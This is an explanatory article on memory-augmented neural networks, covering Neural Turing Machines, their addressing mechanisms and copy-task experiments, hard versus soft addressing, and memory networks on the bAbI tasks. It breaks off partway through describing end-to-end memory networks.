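# Differentiable neural computers and memory-augmented networks: what external memory adds to a neural network, and where it has struggled

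## What external memory is and why networks were given it

A memory-augmented neural network learns to use a store of information separate from its weights. This store, called external memory, holds vectors (lists of numbers), and engineers can enlarge it without adding weights to the network. The best-known designs, from 2014 to 2016, are DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine and its later differentiable neural computer, and Facebook AI Research's memory networks. All address a weakness in how ordinary neural networks keep information while they work through a problem.

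### Weights and activations

An ordinary neural network keeps information in its weights and its activations. The weights are the numbers that multiply signals as they pass from unit to unit. Training changes them, and afterwards they usually stay fixed. The activations are the units' outputs, and they change with every input. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) describes activations as short-term memory and the slowly changing weights as long-term memory. In a translation program, for instance, the weights hold what the network has learned about French, and the activations hold the sentence it is translating.

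Activations can only serve as memory if they outlast the input that produced them. In a recurrent network they do, because the network receives its own previous activations along with each new input. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the update as

x(t) = W σ(x(t−1)) + V u(t) + b

where x(t) is the state (the vector of activations) at step t, u(t) is the new input, W and V are matrices of weights, b is a vector of constants, and σ is a simple squashing function applied to each number. The same W and V serve at every step, so the network can take in a sequence of any length.

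Engineers train such a network by gradient descent. They measure the error of its output, calculate how a tiny change in each weight would alter that error, and move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. They repeat this many thousands of times. For a recurrent network, the calculation is called backpropagation through time. Engineers treat the network as a very deep one, with one copy for each time step and the same weights in every copy, and work backwards from the error through all the copies.

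The length of that chain makes training difficult. The effect of an early input on a late error is a product with one factor for each step between them. If each factor is 0.9, the product over 100 steps is about 0.00003, and training gets almost no information about what the network should have remembered. This is called the vanishing gradient problem, and factors above 1 cause the opposite, an exploding gradient. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that with the logistic sigmoid, a common squashing function whose slope never exceeds 0.25, the factor for a single connection stays below 1 for any weight smaller than 4, so errors tend to vanish, especially early in training.

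Their remedy was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Each of its memory cells feeds back into itself with a fixed weight of 1, so an error signal can travel back through the cell without shrinking or growing. A bare cell of this kind has a flaw, though: the same incoming weight has to let some inputs in and keep others out, and training pulls it both ways. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added gates, units whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and multiply the signal. An input gate controls what enters the cell and an output gate controls what leaves it. Later versions add a forget gate, which gives the update

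c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × u

Here c is the content of the cell, u is the proposed new content, and f and i are the values of the forget and input gates. When f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its content exactly. The original LSTM learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps, and by the mid-2010s LSTMs were the standard networks for sequences.

### Three limits that the LSTM left in place

The LSTM made it practical for a network to retain information for a long time, but it did much less to improve how much information the network could hold or the form in which it was held.

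The most obvious difficulty with enlarging a recurrent network's memory is the size of the network. In a fully connected recurrent network, every unit feeds every other, so a state of N numbers needs on the order of N² weights. *Associative Long Short-Term Memory* (Danihelka, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) reports that, on one task, an LSTM with 128 cells had 72,993 parameters (weights and similar trained numbers), while one with 512 cells had 1,078,305. The larger network had four times the memory but nearly fifteen times the parameters, and it ran at 18% of the smaller one's speed. By contrast, the smallest network trained to copy sequences in *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) had 17,162 parameters and an external memory of 128 locations with 20 numbers in each. Adding locations would have added no parameters. The paper compared this network with an LSTM that had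 1,352,969 parameters.

LSTMs can also suffer from interference, because they have no separate compartment for each fact and a new input can disturb many cells at once. Danihelka and colleagues measured this effect in a simpler system. They multiplied each of a series of photographs by a random key, added all the results into one store of fixed size (a method called superposition), and used the keys to get the photographs back. The error in the recovered images grew in proportion to the number stored. Keeping several scrambled copies of the store and averaging over them reduced the error but required more storage. This is only indirect evidence about LSTMs, since a trained LSTM may organise its state better than a random sum does.

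The last difficulty concerns variables, which in a computer program are temporary placeholders for information (Wayne and Graves, 2016, *Differentiable neural computers*). A program that multiplies x by y works for any two numbers because it refers to the addresses where they are stored. It can run the same procedure on other data by reading from other addresses. A recurrent network has no addresses. It can learn to multiply the pairs in its training data, but its design does not separate the procedure from the values, and it has no ready way to mark one value as x and another as y.

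A recurrent network can in principle do such things without external memory. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, meaning that one with the right weights could simulate any computer program. But they argue that gradient descent should find the right weights more easily if the network has an external memory and does not have to build one out of its own activations.

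### The variable-binding objection

The point about variables has a long history in cognitive science. According to the Neural Turing Machine paper, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made two claims against neural networks in 1988. The first was that networks could not perform variable binding, which means assigning a particular item to a particular slot in a data structure. To understand "Mary spoke to John", for example, one has to put Mary in the subject slot and John in the object slot. The second was that networks with fixed-length inputs could not match what people do with variable-length structures, such as sentences.

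In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a network that represents a belief as a set of active features. For "John loves Mary", the set might be John-as-agent, loves and Mary-as-patient. For "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", it would be John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would have the same set, so the set doesn't show who loves or hates whom. One could add a feature for every combination, such as John-as-the-one-who-loves-Mary, but the number of features would then approach the number of sentences in the language.

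Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that networks "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory". They reasoned that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape) remains the same machine when given more tape, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore what it computes.

Defenders of neural networks objected early. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to many existing attempts to build structured representations in networks. Graves and colleagues cite such work by Geoffrey Hinton, Paul Smolensky and others, and add that recurrent networks handle variable-length sequences without modification.

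External memory addresses the argument about tape most directly, since a memory matrix can gain rows while the network stays the same. It addresses the argument about binding less well. The network can store "Mary" in one location and "John" in another, but it still has to learn to do so, and only experiments can show whether it does. Fodor and Pylyshyn could also claim the design as a concession to their view, since they had always accepted that a network can be used to implement a Turing machine, and a network attached to a readable and writable store is fairly close to one.

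### What counts as external

*One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2016) lists requirements for a scalable memory, which can be adapted into three tests for an external memory. Its capacity must not depend on the number of weights in the network. Its contents must be addressable, so that the network can read or change one item without affecting the rest. The contents must also persist through an episode, which is one self-contained task from the first input to the last output.

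The state of an LSTM fails the first test because adding cells also adds weights. It fails the second because the network has no index for looking up an item, although its gates can protect individual cells. It can pass the third, which the LSTM was designed to do.

A weight matrix fails the first test by definition. The network also cannot retrieve a single learned fact from it, since training usually spreads each fact over many weights. Weights persist, but in ordinary use nothing that happens during an episode changes them.

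A computer's random-access memory (RAM) passes all three, and Graves, Wayne and colleagues use it as their model in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016). They call the differentiable neural computer's memory "external" because the network behaves the same whatever the memory's size, as long as it does not fill up.

The third test requires only that the memory persist within an episode. In the 2014 experiments, Graves and colleagues reset the memory at the start of every sequence. But *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (2017) argues that lifelong learning requires a memory that persists from one example to the next.

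### Why the network cannot simply pick a location

RAM is useless to a network trained by gradient descent because a processor reads from exactly one address at a time. Suppose a network scores three locations 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and reads the one with the highest score. A small change to a weight might raise the first score to 0.91, but the network would still read the first location and its output would not change. The gradient with respect to the scores is therefore zero, and it provides no information about whether the first location was a good choice. If a change is large enough to give another location the highest score, the output jumps, and the gradient is undefined at the jump.

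DeepMind's designs avoid this by reading from every location at once, in different proportions. To find the proportions by content, the network produces a key, a vector that resembles what it is looking for, and compares it with each location by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths.

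A function called softmax then turns the scores into a weighting, a set of non-negative numbers, one per location, that here add up to 1:

w(i) = exp(β s(i)) / Σ exp(β s(j))

where s(i) is the score of location i, the sum runs over all locations, and β is a positive number that sets how sharply the weighting favours the best match. With β at 1, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give weights of about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. With β at 10 they give 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003, which is close to choosing the first location outright. What the network reads is the average of all the locations in these proportions. If the first score now rises from 0.9 to 0.91, with β at 1, its weight rises from 0.472 to 0.474 and the content read shifts slightly. That shift is what gradient descent needs. Graves and colleagues call such reads and writes "blurry".

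### Stacks in the early 1990s

The idea of softening a memory so that a network could learn to use it was about two decades old by then. In *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993) attached a recurrent network to a stack, a memory where items are added to the top (push) and removed from the top (pop). Stacks suit nested structures such as brackets. They also showed why a network should not imitate a stack inside its own state. With just two symbols and a stack up to 20 deep, the network would have to distinguish about two million configurations.

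Other researchers had proposed coding a stack as a single fraction whose binary digits are the stored symbols. This is compact, but a small change to the fraction changes the symbols abruptly, which is the same problem that a hard choice causes. Sun and colleagues made both the stored symbols and the push and pop actions continuous. During training they told the network only whether each whole string was legal, whereas a 1989 network with a memory tape had needed the correct action at every step. They then converted the trained network into an ordinary discrete machine, which correctly handled unseen strings of any length for balanced brackets, for a run of ones followed by equally many zeros, and, with a modified model, for palindromes.

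These languages were tiny, but Mali, Ororbia and Giles (2019), in *The Neural State Pushdown Automata*, found that many recurrent networks, with or without memory, failed to converge or generalised poorly on grammars of this type when they had no prior knowledge built in. A stack is also only partly addressable, because the network must remove the items above an entry before it can reach it.

### Memories to read and memories to write

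The 2014 designs let the network access any memory location, but they differ in how the memory is filled. Memory networks usually store the input by a fixed procedure, for example one sentence per location, and learn only how to read it. In the Neural Turing Machine and the differentiable neural computer, the network also learns what to write, where to write it and what to erase. Graves and colleagues cite this selective writing as the difference between the differentiable neural computer and memory networks.

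A read-only memory is easier to learn to use because the network can't lose information through a bad decision about storage, and the memory grows with the input. But the network cannot revise it. If a story puts John in the playground and later in the office, a read-only memory keeps both sentences, and the network has to work out at reading time which one still holds. With a writable memory, the network can replace the old location with the new one and store intermediate results that never appeared in the input. The network has to learn how to write to memory, though, from errors that show up only when it reads the item back, perhaps many steps later.

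## Reading and writing by weighted attention: the Neural Turing Machine

The Neural Turing Machine, the earlier of DeepMind's two designs with a writable memory, consists of a memory matrix and a controller. Each row of the matrix is a location that holds one vector. The controller is a neural network that receives the input, helps produce the output and operates the memory through heads. Each head produces a weighting over the locations and uses it either to read or to write. The name comes from the Turing machine, whose head moves along a tape one square at a time.

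At every time step, the controller receives the next input and the vectors that its read heads returned at the previous step. It uses these to calculate a short list of numbers for each head. If each location holds 20 numbers and a head can move by at most one place, a read head needs 26 numbers: a key of 20 numbers, a key strength, an interpolation gate, three shift weights and a sharpening exponent. A write head needs 40 more to specify what to erase and what to add. The rest of the time step is fixed arithmetic on these numbers. The whole calculation is differentiable, so training can trace an output error back through the memory to the controller's weights.

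### Reading and writing with a given weighting

Suppose that a head already has its weighting w, whose entries add up to 1. A read head returns

r = Σ w(i) M(i)

where M(i) is the vector at location i. If one location has all the weight, the head returns that vector unchanged. If two locations have half each, it returns their average, which may resemble nothing that the network ever stored.

Graves and colleagues split writing into two parts, on the model of the LSTM's forget and input gates. The head first erases:

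M′(i) = M(i) × (1 − w(i) e)

and then adds:

M″(i) = M′(i) + w(i) a

The erase vector e contains numbers between 0 and 1, the add vector a contains the new content, and the multiplication by the bracket works entry by entry. The erase step sets an entry to zero only if both its weight and its erase value are 1. Since e and a have a separate value for each entry, a head can change part of a vector and leave the rest unchanged. Without the erase step, new content would be added to the old, causing the superposition described in the previous section.

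For example, a write might be meant to replace 0.8 with 0.3 in one entry of a memory location. With a weight of 0.9 and an erase value of 1, the erasure leaves 0.08 and the addition contributes 0.27, for a total of 0.35, which is close enough for most purposes. The same write might also change an entry in a neighbouring location, with a weight of 0.05, from 0.6 to 0.585. After twenty such writes, only about 36% of the neighbour's original content would be left. Blur therefore does more harm in writing than in reading, where it spoils only one result, because a blurred write alters the memory for the rest of the episode.

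### Finding a location by its contents

A head builds its weighting in four operations, in a fixed order. The first, content-based addressing, compares a key with every location, as the previous section described, and gives each location a weight c(i). The controller sets a new key strength, β, at each step. If three locations have similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0, a key strength of 1 gives them weights of about 0.54, 0.24 and 0.22, so nearly half of what the head reads comes from locations that barely match the key. With a key strength of 10, the first location gets 0.9995 of the weight.

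The key strength matters more in a larger memory, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1 and the weights of the poor matches add up. The 2014 experiments used 128 locations. If one of them matches the key perfectly and the other 127 have a similarity of 0, a key strength of 1 gives the perfect match 2% of the weight. A key strength of 10 gives it 99.4%.

### Moving on from the last location

The second operation, interpolation, mixes the result of this lookup with the weighting that the same head used at the previous step:

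b(i) = g c(i) + (1 − g) p(i)

Here p is the previous weighting and g is the interpolation gate, a number between 0 and 1. When g is 1, the head uses only the new lookup, and when g is 0, it keeps the previous weighting. Without this operation, the head would have to find its place by content at every step instead of continuing from where it left off.

The third operation moves the weighting along the memory. The controller produces a shift weighting s, which gives a strength to each permitted move (usually one place back, no move and one place forward), and the head applies a circular convolution:

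v(i) = Σ b(j) s(i − j)

The new weight at location i is the sum of the weights at the locations around it, each multiplied by the strength of the shift from that location to i. The convolution is circular because the first location follows the last. If the forward shift has a strength of 1, the whole weighting moves forward by one location. Without shifts, a head could look up content or stay at the same location, but it could not step through a list.

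Shifts are rarely exact. Graves and colleagues give the example of shift strengths of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which spread a weighting from a single location over three. The central location has 0.8 of the weight after one such shift, 0.66 after two and 0.29 after ten.

The last operation, sharpening, counteracts the spread. The head raises each weight to a power γ, which is at least 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again:

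w(i) = v(i)^γ / Σ v(j)^γ

With an exponent of 2, the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.01, 0.64 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.66, gives the centre about 0.97 and each side about 0.015. If the head shifts and sharpens in this way at every step, the centre settles at about 0.96 however long the sequence. Sharpening can only exaggerate differences that still exist, so a weighting that has split evenly between two locations stays split whatever the exponent.

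Yang and Rush (2016), in *Lie-Access Neural Turing Machines*, regard sharpening as a repair for a flaw in the shift, which generally cannot be reversed exactly. If a head moves forward with strength 0.9 and stays put with strength 0.1, then moves back with the same strengths, only 0.82 of the weight returns to its starting place. In their alternative, each stored item has a position in a continuous space, such as a plane or the surface of a sphere, and the head is a point that moves by exact translations or rotations. Training can still adjust these moves smoothly, and the head can reverse any of them exactly. Yang and Rush found that this design copied and reordered sequences more accurately than more conventional memories.

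### Addressing by content and by position

Interpolation and shifting together provide location-based addressing, in which a head selects locations by their position, for example by moving one place on from the last one. Graves and colleagues use the multiplication of x by y to explain why a network might need this. Content-based addressing works when the controller already has an approximation of what it needs to retrieve, such as part of a record when it needs the whole. But to multiply x by y, the controller has to retrieve values it doesn't have, so it must return to the locations where it stored them.

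A head can use the two kinds of addressing in three ways. It can use a content lookup alone. It can look up an item and then shift to a neighbour of that item. Or it can ignore content and keep shifting from its previous position, which lets it run through a sequence.

Graves and colleagues accept that content-based addressing is in principle more general than location-based addressing, because a location could store a label for its own position along with its data, but they found built-in shifts essential for some forms of generalisation. *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines* (2016) notes that recent work tended to drop location-based addressing, whereas Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, keep the shifts and drop the content lookup.

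### Copying

Graves and colleagues tested the design on five synthetic tasks. They compared a standalone LSTM with two Neural Turing Machines, one with an LSTM controller and one with a feedforward controller, which has no state of its own and can remember only through the external memory. Besides low error, they looked for evidence that the networks had learned compact procedures, namely length generalisation (correct performance on inputs longer than any in training).

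| Task | Training inputs | Parameters, Neural Turing Machine with feedforward controller | Parameters, LSTM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 to 20 vectors | 17,162 | 1,352,969 |
| Repeat copy | 1 to 10 vectors, 1 to 10 repeats | 16,712 | 5,312,007 |
| Associative recall | 2 to 6 items | 146,845 | 1,344,518 |
| Dynamic N-grams | 200 bits | 14,656 | 331,905 |
| Priority sort | 20 vectors | 508,305 | 384,424 |

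In the copy task, the network receives a series of random eight-bit vectors followed by an end marker, then has to reproduce the series with no further input. Both Neural Turing Machines learned the task much faster than the LSTM and reached a lower error.

The difference was larger on longer sequences. The LSTM copied up to 20 vectors almost perfectly, but its output deteriorated quickly beyond that, and the correct opening stretch got shorter as the sequences got longer. The Neural Turing Machine copied test sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120 vectors, it made a few more small errors and one serious one, when it output a single vector twice and pushed every later vector back one place. The result looks nearly correct to a person but scores badly because of this shift. The design could not have copied much longer sequences anyway, since after 128 vectors the heads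 would have wrapped round and overwritten the start.

Graves and colleagues then examined which locations the network used at each step. The weightings were sharp and moved steadily along the memory. During output, the network read from the same locations in the same order as it had written to them, and the vectors it read matched those it had added. They concluded that the network had learned roughly the following algorithm:

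1. Move the head to a starting location.
2. Until the end marker arrives, write each input vector at the head's location and move the head forward by one.
3. Return the head to the starting location.
4. Read the vector there, output it, move forward by one, and repeat.

This is close to what a programmer would write in a low-level language. The network returns to the start of the sequence by content-based addressing and steps along it by shifting the previous weighting. Graves and colleagues think that the procedure would not have extended to long sequences without those shifts, and that the weightings would probably have lost precision over the sequence without sharpening. The algorithm is their interpretation of the memory traces, but the results at lengths of 30 and 50 support it, because a network that had merely fitted the training lengths would not be expected to work past 20.

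The duplicated vector doesn't seem to be an inherent fault of the design. In *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks* (2016), Janez Aleš trained the original architecture on sequences of up to 20 vectors, excluding those in which exactly half the bits were ones, and tested it on sequences of the excluded kind. In 10,000 test sequences of 120 vectors, the only errors were one wrong bit in each of 36 sequences, and no vector was duplicated or missing. Aleš describes this result as representative but does not say how many training runs reached it.

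### Repeating, recalling, predicting and sorting

In the repeat copy task, the input also includes the number of times the network must reproduce the sequence before it outputs an end marker. Graves and colleagues intended it to test whether the network could run one procedure inside another, like a loop in a program. Both kinds of network solved it within the training range, but only the Neural Turing Machine could handle sequences twice as long. When the number of repeats doubled instead, it still copied fairly accurately but lost count, and it output the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. This was probably because the network received the count as a single scaled number and had not learned in training what numbers above the usual range meant.

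Aleš found the same weakness. Doubling only the number of repeats caused errors in 4,418 of 10,000 sequences, while doubling only the sequence length caused errors in 78. Puzzlingly, doubling both caused errors in only 104.

In associative recall, the network receives a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then receives one of them again and must output the item that followed it in the list. The Neural Turing Machine reached almost zero error within about 30,000 training episodes, while the LSTM alone had not done so after a million. The Neural Turing Machine learned faster with a feedforward controller than with an LSTM controller, which suggests that it relied on its external memory. The feedforward version trained on lists of at most 6 items but was nearly perfect on lists of 12, and its average error on lists of 15 was still below one bit per sequence.

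The memory traces show that when the marker at the end of an item arrived, the controller wrote a compressed summary of that item into a single location. When the query came, it computed the same summary again, found the matching location by content, and shifted forward by one to reach the beginning of the next item. The controller learned to combine lookup and shift in this way without being programmed to.

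The dynamic N-grams task required prediction. For each episode Graves and colleagues generated a random table of 32 probabilities, one for each possible series of five bits, which gave the chance that the next bit would be a 1. They then drew 200 bits from the table, and the network had to predict each bit from the earlier ones. The best possible prediction is

(N₁ + ½) / (N₁ + N₀ + 1)

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of ones and zeros that have so far followed the current five bits. If a series has appeared three times and a 1 followed it twice, for example, the best estimate is 2.5/4, or 0.625. The Neural Turing Machine did slightly better than the LSTM but never quite reached the optimum. It appeared to keep a tally for each five-bit series, since it read from the same location whenever a series recurred and wrote to that location at the next step. One of its mistakes came from looking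 up 01111 when the last five bits had been 01101.

For priority sort, the network received 20 vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and had to output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. The Neural Turing Machine was much better at this than the LSTM. It seems to have used each vector's priority to calculate where to write it, so that it could output the sorted list by reading the memory locations in sequence. Graves and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear function of priority to the write locations, and its predictions closely matched where the network had written. The method suits priorities that are spread evenly over a known range, as these were, and might not work for others.

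This was also the design's worst comparison on size, because the feedforward version had more parameters than the LSTM. That version needed eight read and eight write heads for its best performance. Graves and colleagues link the need for many heads to a limit of feedforward controllers. With one read head, such a controller reads only one stored vector per step and cannot hold another for comparison. An LSTM controller can keep earlier reads in its own state, much as a processor keeps values in registers.

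Graves and colleagues called these experiments preliminary. They reported learning curves and individual test sequences, but not how much the results varied between training runs. In *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, Collier and Beel (2018) settled several details that the 2014 description had left open, and reproduced copying, repeat copying and associative recall at the sequence lengths seen in training.

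### Soft and hard addressing

The methods described so far use soft addressing, in which a head touches every location to some degree. With hard addressing, a head picks exactly one location, so a read never returns a mixture and a write never damages a neighbour. The computation needed for each access also need not grow with the size of the memory. However, hard addressing is difficult to train because the choice of a single location has no useful gradient.

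One way round this is a method called REINFORCE. The network treats its weighting as a set of probabilities and uses them to pick a location at random. If the final result is better than expected, training makes the choices that led to it more likely, and if it is worse, less likely. On average this pushes the network's weights in the right direction, but each result reflects many choices, so it gives very noisy information about any one of them.

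Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, used REINFORCE to train where the heads moved and ordinary backpropagation to train what the network wrote. They tested the network on five tasks that involved copying or reordering symbols. With an LSTM controller, it learned two tasks, copying and removing duplicates. It learned all five only with a controller that had built-in routes for passing a symbol from the input to the memory or output. Even then, they had to start with short sequences and lengthen them gradually; otherwise the network never got beyond about five symbols. On four of the five tasks, the network did not use the memory tape, because it could move back and forth over its input instead.

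Evolutionary search avoids gradients. It generates many randomly varied networks, keeps the best performers, and repeats. Merrild, Rasmussen and Risi (2017), in *HyperENTM*, describe an earlier evolved Neural Turing Machine with hard addressing and hard shifts. It learned to copy sequences and then copied much longer ones perfectly, but it had trouble with vectors of more than 8 bits. Merrild and colleagues instead evolved a compact rule that generated the network's connections, and some networks evolved on 9-bit vectors could copy 1,000-bit vectors without further training. The search took a lot of computation for such a simple task, with up to 10,000 generations of 500 networks each.

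Hard addressing can also help a gradient-trained network handle larger memories. *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* (2016) describes a tree-shaped memory from which the network picks one leaf at random according to learned probabilities. A soft version, which blended all the leaves, had exact gradients but generalised less well to larger memories.

### The Dynamic Neural Turing Machine

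*Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes* (Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues, 2016) provides the most direct comparison of soft and hard addressing. Its design gives each memory location two vectors. The content vector starts each episode at zero, and the network reads and writes it as usual. The address vector labels the location's position and consists of trained weights that stay fixed after training. A head compares its key with both vectors together, so it can find a location by its contents, its learned address, or a mixture of the two. The head also doesn't have to move by fixed steps, because the network can learn to go from any address to any other.

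The learned addresses are ordinary weights, and adding locations adds more of them, so the design loses part of the independence between memory size and network size that the original had. In early trials with recurrent controllers, the network sometimes used the addresses simply as extra weights and did not use the writable contents. Gulcehre and colleagues discouraged this by adding a penalty during training when the read head pointed to places where the write head had not been.

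In the hard version, the network samples one location from the weighting during training and learns by REINFORCE. After training, it always takes the location with the largest weight. Gulcehre and colleagues tested both versions on bAbI, a set of 20 synthetic tasks in which a network reads a short story and answers a question about it. They trained a separate network on 10,000 examples for each task and averaged the error over all 20 tasks.

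| Controller | Soft addressing, error | Hard addressing, error |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, one memory access per step | 29.51% | 27.93% |
| Recurrent, three memory accesses per step | 24.24% | 21.79% |
| Feedforward | 12.81% | 68.30% |

With a recurrent controller, hard addressing did slightly better. The margin is small for networks trained only once per task, but hard addressing also did better when Gulcehre and colleagues encoded the sentences differently. They suggest that some tasks require retrieving one fact exactly, which blending memory entries interferes with. On the task about lists and sets, for instance, hard addressing with three accesses cut the error from 11.02% to 0.74%.

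With a feedforward controller, by contrast, soft addressing did far better than hard. Such a controller depends entirely on the external memory, and it failed to learn to use that memory when trained with REINFORCE. Starting with soft addressing and gradually switching to hard reduced the error from 68.30% to 37.79%, which was still about three times the error with soft addressing. When Gulcehre and colleagues trained the network with soft addressing and switched to hard only afterwards, the error rose from 12.81% to 57.21%, so the trained network must have relied heavily on blends of several locations.

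Hard addressing had no clear advantage on other tasks. Both versions learned to copy, but only the soft one learned associative recall. In recognising handwritten digits from pixels presented one at a time in a scrambled order, the soft version was right 93.4% of the time and the better of two hard versions 92.3%. Hard addressing seems to help where exact retrieval matters and the controller has some memory of its own, but soft addressing is much easier to train.

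The same experiments cast some doubt on whether shifts help outside tasks like copying. On bAbI, an original Neural Turing Machine with both kinds of addressing had an average error of 31.42%, against 33.60% with content-based addressing alone. With three accesses per step, the two were almost equal, at 32.85% and 32.76%. An LSTM without external memory had an error of 36.41%, so the writable memory helped only a little. A memory network that stored every sentence as it arrived, without having to learn to write, had an error of 4.24%. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of learning what to store and how to change it.

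## Storing facts and querying them in several steps: memory networks

*Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) introduced a network that stores its input by a fixed procedure and learns only how to search what it has stored. The paper appeared shortly before the Neural Turing Machine and applied the design to questions about short stories and general facts. Many of these questions need more than one fact, so the network searches its memory repeatedly, using what it finds in one search to guide the next.

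### Four components

A memory network has four components:

- Input converts incoming text into the network's internal form.
- Generalisation updates the memory when new input arrives.
- Output searches the memory for whatever bears on the question.
- Response turns the result of the search into an answer.

In the version that Weston and colleagues built, the first two components do little more than put each sentence into the next free location. The network never changes the sentence afterwards. The researchers chose the name "generalisation" because more ambitious versions could compress or revise old entries.

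The output component gives every stored sentence a score for how well it matches the question x, and picks the best:

o₁ = argmax s(x, m(i))

Here m(i) is the sentence at location i, and argmax means the value of i that gives the highest score. The component then searches again, this time scoring each sentence against the question and the first sentence together:

o₂ = argmax s([x, m(o₁)], m(i))

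The response component scores every word in the vocabulary against the question and the two sentences, and answers with the highest-scoring word. To calculate a score, the network counts the words in each text, ignoring their order (a "bag of words"), and multiplies the counts by a matrix of trained weights to get a short vector called an embedding. The score is the inner product of the two embeddings.

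Suppose Joe picks up the milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. To answer "Where is the milk now?", a memory network should first find "Joe left the milk" and then "Joe travelled to the office", which gives "office". It needs two searches because no sentence mentions both the milk and the office.

### Why the hard choice needed labels

Picking the single best sentence is a hard choice, so it has no useful gradient. Weston and colleagues got round this by labelling the supporting sentences in the training data. For each search, training then applied the penalty

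max(0, γ − s(x, right) + s(x, wrong))

where γ is a margin, set at 0.1. If the right sentence scores 0.80 and a wrong one 0.75, the penalty is 0.05, and training pushes the two scores apart. If the wrong one scores 0.60, there is no penalty. The gradient comes from the scores themselves and never has to pass through the choice. After training, the network needs no labels.

"Memory Networks" tested its model on questions about a simulated world of four characters, three objects and five rooms, using 3,000 questions for training. In the hardest setting, the network answered 99.9% of questions correctly with two searches of its memory and 44.4% with one, while an LSTM answered 29.0% correctly. The network could also handle names that were not in its training data, by representing an unknown word through the words around it. It correctly answered questions about where Bilbo, Frodo and the ring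 were, although this was a single story.

The same design could hold far more than the 128 memory locations used in the Neural Turing Machine experiments. Weston and colleagues stored 14 million simple facts, such as "Milne wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*", and searched them once per question. Comparing a question with every fact was slow, so they grouped words of similar meaning into clusters and compared each question only with facts that shared a cluster with it. This made the search about 80 times faster and lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 0.72 to 0.71.

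The need for these labels was the main obstacle to wider use. A simulation can produce them automatically, but most collections of real questions come with answers only.

### The bAbI tasks

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) extended the simulated world into the 20 bAbI tasks, each of which tests one skill, to find out which kinds of question such networks could handle. The simulation works like a text adventure game. Characters carry out commands such as "joe go playground" and "joe get football", and a simple grammar turns the commands into sentences, with some variety in the verbs. The program tracks where everything is, so it can also generate questions, correct answers and labels for the supporting sentences. The vocabulary is about 150 words, and a task typically has four characters, six places and three objects.

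| Tasks | Skill | Sample question or statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Combining one, two or three facts | Where was the apple before the kitchen? |
| 4–5 | Telling apart the parties to a relation | What is the bedroom north of? |
| 6, 9, 10 | Yes/no questions, negation, uncertainty | Fred is no longer in the office. |
| 7–8 | Counting and listing | How many objects is Daniel holding? |
| 11–13 | Pronouns and joint subjects | Then they went to the garden. |
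| 14 | Expressions of time | Yesterday Julie was at school. |
| 15–16 | Deduction and induction | Lily is a swan. Lily is white. Greg is a swan. What color is Greg? |
| 17–18 | Relative position and size | Will the box fit in the suitcase? |
| 19 | Finding a route | How do you go from den to kitchen? |
| 20 | Motives | Why did John go to the kitchen? |

Researchers use two versions of the bAbI tasks, with 1,000 or 10,000 training questions per task. A person who can read the language could score 100%. A network passes a task if it answers at least 95% of the test questions correctly. The bAbI paper calls this threshold arbitrary, and counting failed tasks can exaggerate small differences, since a network with a 4.9% error rate passes a task that one with a 5.1% error rate fails.

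With 1,000 questions per task, the 2014 memory network averaged 75% accuracy and an LSTM 49%. The memory network could not handle questions that needed more than two facts or depended on word order. An extended version with a variable number of searches, some sensitivity to word order and a more flexible scoring function reached 93%. It still failed at counting, lists, relative position and route finding. More training data solved the first two, but 10,000 examples were not enough for the others. Weston and colleagues thought those would require a general search procedure inside the network.

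They did not regard bAbI as a substitute for real text. They thought a network that failed a task would probably fail on real problems of the same kind, but one that passed all 20 might still be far from understanding language.

### The end-to-end memory network

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed the need for labels by making the choice of sentence soft. Their network converts each stored sentence into two vectors: m(i), which it uses for matching, and c(i), which it uses for output. It converts the question into a vector u. Each conversion has its own matrix of trained weights. The network then calculates

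p(i) = softmax(u · m(i))

o = Σ p(i) c(i)

Here p(i) is the weight of sentence i and o is the read result. The method is the Neural Turing Machine's soft read, except that the network compares vectors by their inner product instead of their cosine similarity. It therefore has no separate key strength, and vectors of larger magnitude give sharper weightings.

A sentence needs two vectors because the words that make it relevant to a question often differ from the words that answer it. For example, "John went to the playground" matches a question about where John is because it mentions John, but the answer is "playground".

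Sukhbaatar and colleagues call each such read a hop. After every hop, the network adds the result to the query:

u(k+1) = u(k) + o(k)

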